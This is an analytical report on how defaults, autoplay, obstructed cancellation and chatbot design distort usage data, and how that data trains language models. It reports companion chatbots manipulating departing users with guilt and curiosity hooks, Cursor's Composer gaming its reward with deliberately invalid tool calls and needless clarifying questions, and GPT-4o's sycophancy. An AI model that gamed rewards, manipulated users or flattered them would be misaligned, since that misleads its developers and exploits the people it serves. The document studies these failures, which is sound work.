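If the 11% who accepted the plain offer are the share who wanted the plan (w), the other 89% did not want it. The mild version added 14 percentage points, so the false-use rate u is 14/89, or about 16%. Those 14 points make up 56% of the 25% who accepted the mild version. These figures assume that everyone who would accept the plain offer would accept the other versions too. The true shares are higher if the extra steps annoyed some of them into refusing, or if some people accepted even the plain offer carelessly.

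The aggressive version drove about one person in eight out of the experiment, so the acceptance rate depends on whether drop-outs are counted. A company that measures acceptance only among people who finish its sign-up screens would report 42% instead of 37%. Its figures would leave out more of the refusals as it made refusing harder.

The mild version is more worrying for anyone who relies on the data, because it more than doubled acceptance without the strong backlash that the aggressive version provoked. A company watching for complaints might notice nothing wrong. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones, so a feature could look more popular among less educated customers in the logs even if they wanted it no more than anyone else.

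### Changing people's search engine

People who accept an offer once may not keep using what they accepted. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's use of Google and Microsoft's Bing over a longer period. In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel. A browser extension recorded participants' searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final sample had 1,461 people, 96% of whom normally used Google.

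The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups. They helped one group set whichever default search engine they liked. They offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and didn't remind them to switch back afterward. They offered a third group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then required them to choose a default again. A small control group got instructions about bookmarks.

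| Offer to Google users | People | Bing's share of searches in the paid period | Bing's share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookmark instructions | 52 | – | 1% |
| Free choice of default | 149 | – | 2.5% |
| Payment for two days, no reminder | 136 | 73% | 40% |
| Payment for 14 days, then a free choice | 385 | 60% | 22% |

(The last row leaves out people whose Bing results the researchers altered.)

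When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing, which means few of them were using Google merely because switching was a nuisance. Among people who normally used Bing, 14% moved to Google when asked to choose. Most of these people had Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, so the result suggests that about one in seven of Bing's recorded users was there because of the default, though the group had only 32 people.

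Changing the default had a much larger effect. Of the people who could earn $10 for using Bing for two days, 81% accepted. They were free to return to Google on the third day, but they still made 66% of their searches on Bing after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those who had stayed why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, a difference that a search log doesn't show.

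The people with the 14-day offer provide a check on those answers because they had to choose again at the end. Among those who had earned the payment, Bing's share in the last week of the experiment was 35%. Compared with the 46% above, this suggests that about a quarter of the lasting Bing use in the two-day group (11 of 46 points) would have disappeared if someone had asked people to choose. That may be an underestimate, since people willing to spend two weeks on Bing probably minded it less to begin with. Allcott and colleagues point to the wider gap between 40% and 22%, but that gap is wider partly because more people took the two-day offer. For the same $10 payment, 81% switched for two days and 58% for two weeks.

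For some people who took $10 for the longer period, the extension reversed the order of the links on each Bing page without their knowledge, putting the most relevant ones at the bottom. People noticed the drop in quality. Their ratings of Bing improved much less than those of people who saw the normal order, and the share of result pages on which they clicked an ordinary link fell by 7.5 percentage points, from about 34%. Yet Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

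Counts of use were therefore a poor guide to quality, even when clicks on individual results reflected the damage. The click rate on advertisements roughly doubled on the scrambled pages, from 1.7% to 3.6%, presumably because the ads compared well with the links around them. A company that treated ad clicks as a sign of satisfaction would have concluded that scrambling the pages improved them.

### People who would have chosen the feature, or come to like it

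If nearly everyone wants a feature, turning it on by default saves them from doing it themselves and puts few false records in the log. Google's place as the default search engine in Chrome seems to be such a case, at least judged by what people want before trying anything else. Almost all the Google users who had a free choice chose Google again.

The same defence doesn't work for the identity theft plan. If the extra people who accepted under the mild version would have chosen the plan anyway, the plain offer should have attracted them too. The mild version more than doubled acceptance even though it lacked the aggressive version's screens, which arguably changed people's minds by teaching them about a real danger. The experiment can't show whether anyone would have come to like the plan, since nobody got to use it.

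Microsoft says it installs Copilot so that users can "easily discover" its features, and the search experiment supports this argument. Bing got 2.5% of searches when people chose freely and 22% when they chose freely after being offered a paid trial, counting those who had declined it. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating among people who took the $10 trial rose from −1.43 to about −0.90. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). Getting used to Bing is weaker evidence of its quality than finding it better than expected, but either can make a person want to keep using it.

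The share of people who want a feature can change once they try it. If 2.5% of people want something before they try it and 22% want it afterwards, a company that trusts only choices made before exposure will underestimate demand. But the company can't assume that everyone who keeps using the feature has come to want it. In the two-day group, between 38% (based on people's stated reasons) and about 76% (based on a comparison with the 14-day group) of the lasting use came from people who wanted Bing, and the rest came from inattention.

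Defaults also matter less to some people than to others. A $1 payment moved 31% of searches to Bing for two weeks, so many Google users were close to indifferent, but even $25 moved only 74%. Using a model of these choices, Allcott and colleagues estimated that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points. The average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with Bing despite strongly preferring Google. If browsers started with Bing and later asked people to choose, the model predicts that Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and users would on average be about as well off as before. Both estimates depend on the model's finding that 34% of users never give any attention to their default.

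Delaying the question until people have tried the product also improves data quality, because the recorded choice comes from someone who knows what they are choosing. A "Maybe later" prompt, by contrast, appears before the person has tried anything and keeps reappearing until they say yes.

The percentages from search should not be applied directly to AI features. Prolific's participants answer surveys for money and may be unusually willing to change their habits for $10, and the experiment covered only desktop computers. A more important difference is that people need a search engine anyway. Someone who forgets that their default is Bing will keep searching with it, while someone who forgets about a Copilot icon in the Start menu won't click it. Inattention therefore inflates use most when the AI is part of a task people would do anyway, as with Qwant's answer box or WhatsApp's search bar.

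## Time spent and retention when leaving is hard

Companies usually trust time spent and repeat visits more than clicks, because these take more of the user's time. An accidental tap takes a fraction of a second, but few people watch a whole film by accident. Yahoo's researchers relied on this difference when they used dwell time to find accidental clicks. Netflix also judges changes to its service by how much people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which Netflix compared recommendation systems by the hours people viewed and the number of days on which they played something. Developers also use return rates to choose between versions of a chatbot, as the next section explains.

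All this assumes that people will stop when they have had enough. But time spent also includes waiting for a slow answer, scrolling past an AI summary and looking for the cancellation page. If a chatbot takes 30 seconds longer to reply, recorded use rises by 30 seconds per question, unless the company subtracts the waiting time.

Automatic continuation causes a bigger problem because ignoring an autoplaying video or a renewal notice adds another episode or month to the log, while ignoring a button adds no click. The false-use rate u is then the chance that a person who no longer wants the service fails to stop it, which depends on how hard it is to stop and how closely they are paying attention.

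### Netflix without autoplay

When a Netflix episode ends, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. Viewers have been able to turn autoplay off since 2020, but only in the account settings on the website. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effects of turning it off.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned 38 to turn it off and 38 to leave it on, and used a browser extension to check the setting. After 10 to 17 days, the participants requested their viewing histories from Netflix, as privacy laws allow, and gave them to the researchers. The histories also covered the six months before the experiment, so the researchers could compare how each group's viewing had changed.

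| Measure | Average before the experiment | Effect of turning autoplay off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | 17.6 minutes less |
| Gap between videos in a session | about 1 minute | 24 seconds more |
| Time between sessions | about 18 hours | no clear change |

Both groups watched more than before, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix, but viewing increased less in the group without autoplay. The first effect therefore does not mean that viewing fell from 50 minutes to 29. Session length is easier to interpret because it stayed about the same in the control group and fell in the group without autoplay.

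The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers compared it with the groups' viewing in 164 earlier 11-day periods. Those periods overlapped heavily, and the six months they covered contain only about 16 separate 11-day periods.

Even so, autoplay seems to affect viewing time far more than the quality of recommendations does. The better recommendations in Netflix's experiment raised viewing hours by 0.37%, or about 11 seconds a day for someone who watches 50 minutes. Even if the true effect of autoplay were only a tenth of the estimate, it would be more than ten times as large as that gain. A team that compares versions of a product by hours of use could therefore choose a version that is harder to stop using over one with better content. Visits may be a safer measure because the time between sessions did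 not clearly change, though a study of 76 people could easily miss a modest effect.

The 21 minutes of viewing depended on the autoplay default, and some of it was welcome. One participant wanted autoplay back to avoid leaving a "comfortable bed" to find the remote. About half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it on again, about a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided. Other participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and the viewing history doesn't record whether anyone was awake. Participants' sense of control doesn't help much in identifying welcome viewing either. Before the experiment, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, yet 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on.

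### Chatbots that respond to a goodbye with guilt or curiosity

Autoplay keeps people watching by starting the next video without a prompt when they might otherwise stop. Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, can instead try to talk the user out of leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

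The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used what they classed as emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The test doesn't show that the companies intended this, since several of the apps host many characters, some written by users.

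To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 participants chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, which used a blander neutral reply, 1,137 other people read one of these farewell exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

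| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
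| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

The paper's headline claim is that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by close to that much. Time rose about sixfold, and the largest increase, 82 seconds, added about 9% to a 15-minute chat.

Participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment after the chatbot's reply, and the researchers tested which of these feelings accounted for the extra use. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" hook. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply, but not for the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra use. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a 15-minute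 chat, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hook worked just as well after a five-minute chat.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was being polite. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A company that counts messages would record these replies as engagement, and a training system that rewards longer conversations would treat them the same way.

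One weakness is that the participants had not decided to leave; the experimenters told them to say goodbye when their required time was up, and some may have been happy to continue. The curiosity hook is also a less clear case than the others, because someone who asks what the "one more thing" is does want to know, as does someone who clicks on a misleading headline. Messages sent in anger or out of politeness are much weaker evidence of a preference for the chatbot.

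### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

Subscription services can obstruct people from leaving for much longer. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership, without their knowledge and then made it hard for them to cancel.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) described a cancellation process that Amazon named "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The complaint alleged that executives slowed or rejected simpler versions because they hurt the company's finances. According to Quartz, the complaint counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process, while joining took one or two clicks. Clicking a button labelled "End Membership" only started this process and did not cancel the membership.

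Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime* cited internal documents, obtained by the news site Insider, that showed a 14% fall in cancellations after Amazon introduced Iliad. This was a comparison over time rather than an experiment, and some members may have changed their minds when they saw what they would lose. Still, the figure helps show how obstruction appears in the data. Suppose 2% of members used to cancel each month. A 14% fall brings that down to 1.72%, so monthly retention rises from 98% to 98.28%, which hardly looks suspicious. But the average membership now lasts 58 months instead of 50, and an analyst could easily credit the extra eight months to a better service.

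Amazon settled in September 2025, just after the trial began. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, provide a clear button for declining Prime, make cancelling similar to joining, and pay for an independent monitor. Amazon said it had already made these changes, some of them years earlier, and told TheWrap (*Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*) that it had "always followed the law".

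The FTC estimated that the alleged practices affected 35 million people. That figure combines people who never meant to join Prime with people who had trouble leaving, so it doesn't show how many unwilling members Prime had at any one time. People who joined by mistake may never have wanted Prime, but those who had trouble cancelling may have wanted it for years, with only their last few renewals wrongly suggesting that they still did.

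### Copilot as part of a Microsoft 365 subscription

Amazon's members were deciding about one product, but Microsoft 365 subscribers in Australia were deciding about several at once. In October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the home versions of the subscription, which includes Word and Excel. It raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

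The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court a year later. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers saw a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, only after they had selected "Cancel subscription" and moved to the next page. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), its initial court filing, alleges that Microsoft hid the plan to increase Copilot's uptake, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of it.

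Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. The law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that this was not a settlement. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Microsoft had filed its defence but the court had not ruled. Microsoft admits that neither the emails nor its announcement mentioned Classic. It argues that subscribers expect new features, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people about to leave. It also points to a January 2025 blog post that did mention Classic. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty winning with these arguments.

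The Italian Competition Authority and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) are investigating the same changes. The CMA opened its investigation on July 27, 2026 and has made no finding, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). The CMA says it will provide an update by the end of the year.

Whatever the courts decide, renewals of such a bundle reveal little about demand for the AI. Let V be what the office software is worth to a subscriber each year, C what Copilot is worth to them, and P the price. An attentive subscriber renews if

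V + C > P

When the bundle costs A$159, a person who values the office software at A$200 will renew even if they would pay A$30 to be rid of Copilot. A person who values the software at A$100 will renew only if Copilot is worth more than A$59 to them. If both renew, their records are the same, so the renewal rate can't show how many people want Copilot. It does show how many find the whole bundle worth its price, which is useful to an investor, and that few people dislike Copilot enough to give up Word.

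A steady renewal rate after the price rise doesn't show that subscribers wanted Copilot, because people who value the office software at well over A$159 would have paid the extra A$50 even if they got nothing extra for it. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, argued that the apps are essential to many people and have few substitutes. Subscribers could switch Copilot off from January 2025, but doing so did not lower their bill. Whether their renewals count as forced interactions depends on whether a plan that appears only partway through cancellation is a practical alternative.

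Showing everyone both plans at renewal would have produced much better evidence, since choosing the more expensive one would suggest that Copilot was worth at least A$50 to the subscriber. Even then, some people might have paid more just to avoid another change, because Microsoft planned to discontinue Classic and give it no further AI updates. The number who chose Classic from the cancellation page is a poor substitute, because those people were already trying to leave. The refund offer was better because it wasn't limited to people trying to leave, but it required people to act, so those who kept Copilot include anyone who ignored the message.

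Microsoft could also compare renewals between subscribers who use Copilot and those who don't, but heavy users of the office software are probably more likely both to try Copilot and to renew. Netflix faced this problem when it estimated how much an unnamed new type of entertainment improved retention. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) reports that a standard regression gave an estimate four times as high as a more careful analysis did, even though it controlled for people's earlier viewing. The true effect is unknown, but the gap shows how easily a company can credit a feature with keeping people who would have stayed anyway.

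### Do people who dislike a service leave in the end?

Retention data is often defended on the grounds that people who dislike a service will eventually cancel, so those who remain after a year or two must want it. According to *Amazon prime ftc dark patterns lawsuit*, the FTC claimed that an Amazon executive was comfortable with Prime's sign-up designs for a related reason. He allegedly thought that even people who joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay. Long-run retention would be good evidence that members want the service if every accidental member either left or came to like it.

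How well this works depends on how much faster unwilling subscribers leave than willing ones. Suppose 1,000 people join in the same month, 400 of them don't want the service, and nobody changes their mind. Willing subscribers leave at 2% a month. The table compares three assumptions about how quickly the unwilling ones leave. The last uses the estimate from the previous section's search-engine experiment that 34% of users never give any attention to their default.

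| How unwilling subscribers leave | All subscribers remaining after 12 months | Unwilling share after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% leave each month | 48% | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| 5% leave each month | 69% | 38% | 31% | 24% |
| 34% never leave; of the rest, 30% leave each month | 61% | 29% | 23% | 27% |

With an easy exit, the defence holds, and after a year almost everyone still subscribed wants the service. With a hard exit, nearly a third of the remaining subscribers don't want it, yet retention looks better, at 69% instead of 48%. In the last case, waiting eventually makes the data worse. Almost all the attentive subscribers who don't want the service have gone by the end of the first year. After that, only people who want the service leave, so the share who have forgotten their subscription grows.

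Even an easy exit removes unwilling subscribers only from the records of people who joined long ago. If 1,000 people join every month on the same terms, the total always includes some unwilling subscribers who joined recently and haven't left yet. Once the total stabilises, about 4% of all subscribers are unwilling if 30% of the unwilling ones leave each month, and about 21% if only 5% do.

The defence is therefore most convincing for a service with a noticeable charge, quick cancellation and good alternatives. It is weaker for a free app or a small monthly payment, which people can forget about, and for Microsoft 365, where leaving means giving up Word. It is also stronger against irritating designs than against pleasant ones. People who read the chatbot's needy or coercive replies were much more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" hook, which kept people longest, did not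 increase their intention to quit. These were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and nobody has shown whether real users would tire of the hook after hearing it every evening.

Retention also depends on the service as a whole. Someone who resents autoplay may still like Netflix and stay subscribed, so unwanted episodes will keep appearing in their viewing history.

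## How language models are trained on user behaviour

An unwanted episode in a Netflix viewing history mainly affects what Netflix recommends to that viewer. When a company trains a language model on user behaviour, a false record can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers to everyone. Developers can turn behaviour into rewards during training or use it to pick which conversations the model learns from. After training, they can also use it to decide which of several versions to release.

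The most detailed public account comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In December 2026, Smith reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build.

### Rewarding a key press

Cursor first trained on live behaviour with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

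0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The training method, a policy gradient, makes outputs more likely if they earned a positive reward and less likely if they earned a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward. It needs records of how people responded to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects responses and trains again, every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often.

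However, some acceptances are slips by programmers who pressed Tab to indent a line. Let p now be the chance that the user wants the suggestion, and u the false-use rate among users who don't. The recorded acceptance rate is then p + u(1 − p), and the model earns a positive reward whenever

p > (0.25 − u)/(1 − u)

With u at 5%, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward if more than about 21% of users want it. With u at 10%, the threshold falls to about 17%, and with u above 25%, even suggestions that nobody wants have a positive expected reward. The 0.75 reward for one slip cancels the penalties for three genuine rejections. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and depends partly on the size of the suggestion. The company does not say whether an acceptance still counts if the user undoes it a second later.

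Rejections can be false too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is a guide to an open-source version of the method, which records a rejection when the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends longer than that thinking or answering the phone is recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

### Training Composer on live sessions

Composer is a larger Cursor model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains it on live sessions:

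1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and Cursor's systems convert billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards.
2. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of those rewards.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
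4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users, whose responses start the next round.

A round takes about five hours. The main advantage is that real users replace simulated ones, because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

Live training comes last, after the model has learned to reason and use tools in simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Federico Cassano, the research lead for the later Composer 2, explained that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, pointed out that developers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation and compare the results, but a live session gives them only one attempt. A false record from a live session therefore can't be checked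 against other attempts at the same task. Cursor compensates with very large batches, but these average out only random errors.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among users of "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error and do not say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative, and 10% of answers previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, about 9.7% would now. Some of that small improvement may come from faster replies.

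These are better measures than usage counts, which would be weak evidence about Composer because Auto users hadn't chosen it. But once an edit is in the file, keeping it takes no action. It may remain because the programmer liked it, never read it or abandoned the project. Counting dissatisfied messages also leaves out people who give up without writing one, so a model that drove such people away could seem to be improving.

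### How Composer exploited gaps in the records

Cursor has published two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Both arose from gaps in what Cursor recorded.

Composer has to issue a tool call in a valid format to run a command or read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, presumably because they looked like useless data. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model succeeds at a task 20% of the time. Attempting the task gives an average reward of −0.6, while an invalid call gives 0. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and treating them as failures.

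Yahoo's filter for accidental clicks had a similar flaw, because deleting records changed what the remaining ones meant. Yahoo's model could not make people click by accident, but Composer could determine through its behaviour which of its own records Cursor discarded. A model in training can do the same under any rule that discards suspicious interactions, if it can provoke them.

The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Some questions are useful, but asking more of them never lowered the reward, and the editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the formula. The log did not record the effort users spent answering unnecessary questions. A programmer who needs the code has little choice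 but to reply, so the reply comes close to a forced interaction. A company that rewarded longer conversations would have counted the reply in Composer's favour.

Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about such failures. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Their confidence depends on that condition. Cursor could see these problems because broken calls are easy to count and the editing rate was visibly falling. But if Composer's reward rose because fewer people read its edits, Cursor's charts would show an improvement.

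### Learning from what users write next

Chatbot developers have fewer key presses to work with, so much of the research uses the user's next message as feedback. A user who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" implies that the chart was incomplete. Liu and colleagues looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat comes from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots.

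The first difficulty is recognising feedback. Liu and colleagues checked every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations for feedback, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, do the same. Only 61% of the messages the model flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. About four in ten flagged messages were therefore misclassified, which is a separate problem from whether users meant what they wrote.

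Praise also had limits as a training signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users, especially on LMSYS, praised the chatbot for complying with harmful requests. These users did like the answers, so their praise was neither accidental nor forced, but a developer would not want to train on it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace those users had complained about, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as a guide. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these new answers. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer real-user requests from WildBench.

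| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint ignored | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint ignored | WildBench, complaint used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of four cases on the short questions and worsened them in all four on the longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

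Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They asked Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Yet a stronger model acting as judge often preferred the revisions made without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It seemed to favour changes of style over corrections.

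The figures from real conversations are shaky because another AI model was used to assess whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The evidence is better for answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors. Agreement there was 0.81, and the assessing model still selected Gemini's corrected answer only 55% of the time. Part of the drop in the WildBench scores may therefore come from the assessing model. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they haven't shown that the complaints would have improved Vicuna or Mistral.

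Their experiment with less informative feedback is more relevant to clicks and exits. Feedback that explained how to correct an inserted error raised the share of errors fixed by about 9 percentage points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 and 10 points. A developer can learn at most that an answer was wrong from a closed chat window, and often less, since satisfied people close the window too.

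Even a sincere correction may apply only to the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that is poor evidence that the next person who asks will want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which corrections should apply to everyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% passed.

### Using the model to interpret the reply

Researchers can also skip the step of labelling messages as praise or complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reread its own answer after seeing the user's next message. For each token in the answer, the training signal is

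A = log(probability of the token given the reply / probability without the reply)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. When the complaint is included in the context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so their A is negative and training makes them rarer. If a token's probability drops from 80% to 20%, A is about −1.4. If the probability doesn't change, A is zero and the token contributes nothing to training.

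The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had filtered for signs of feedback. Only about 3% of WildChat passes that filter. The team then repeated the training with 14,000 random conversations.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
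| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mostly maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

Without the filter, most of the gains shrank by about half or more, and the maths and coding score fell below its starting point. Still, the damage was small for such noisy data.

One reason may be that irrelevant replies have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", A was close to zero throughout the email. The method should therefore be fairly robust to messages typed into the wrong window, although the evidence consists of illustrative examples and the team did not specifically test accidental messages. It is less robust to messages that the answer itself provoked. An irritated reply to a companion chatbot's guilt trip would probably produce a strong signal, because it is about the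 chatbot's last message. That signal could be useful if the model interpreted the irritation as criticism, but a polite reply might reinforce the guilt trip.

The method also cannot use conversations in which the person leaves after one answer, so the team had to leave out about 6,000 of the 20,000 filtered conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model into bad behaviour.

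### Mouse and eye movements

Mouse and eye movements can help predict which chatbot answer a reader prefers, even when the reader writes nothing. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, published in June 2026, 59 paid workers asked chatbots questions and made 695 choices between two answers shown side by side. Reward models given only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used reading times and positions from the mouse and webcam reached 64%.

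The real improvement is probably smaller. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later used for testing, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without this selection, the model used every measurement and scored 61%.

The team then used the predictions to train eight small language models and had another model rate their answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions made from text alone raised the average rating by 0.12 points. Predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35, but those that used both mouse and eye data raised it by only 0.19, even though they had predicted the workers' choices best. The researchers suspect that the models learned from errors in the eye tracking.

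The experiment also forced some use by requiring workers to ask at least three questions and stay for at least 90 seconds on each topic. Someone who finished reading after a minute still had to spend another 30 seconds somewhere on the page. Chang and colleagues did not estimate how much this affected the reading times they recorded. Unlike ordinary users, the workers also had a reason to compare the answers, because they had to state a preference after every question.

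### Return visits and the choice of a GPT-4o version

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. User feedback contributed to the sycophancy at two stages.

During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These ratings are explicit feedback. Nothing suggests that many were accidental, and users probably did like the flattery.

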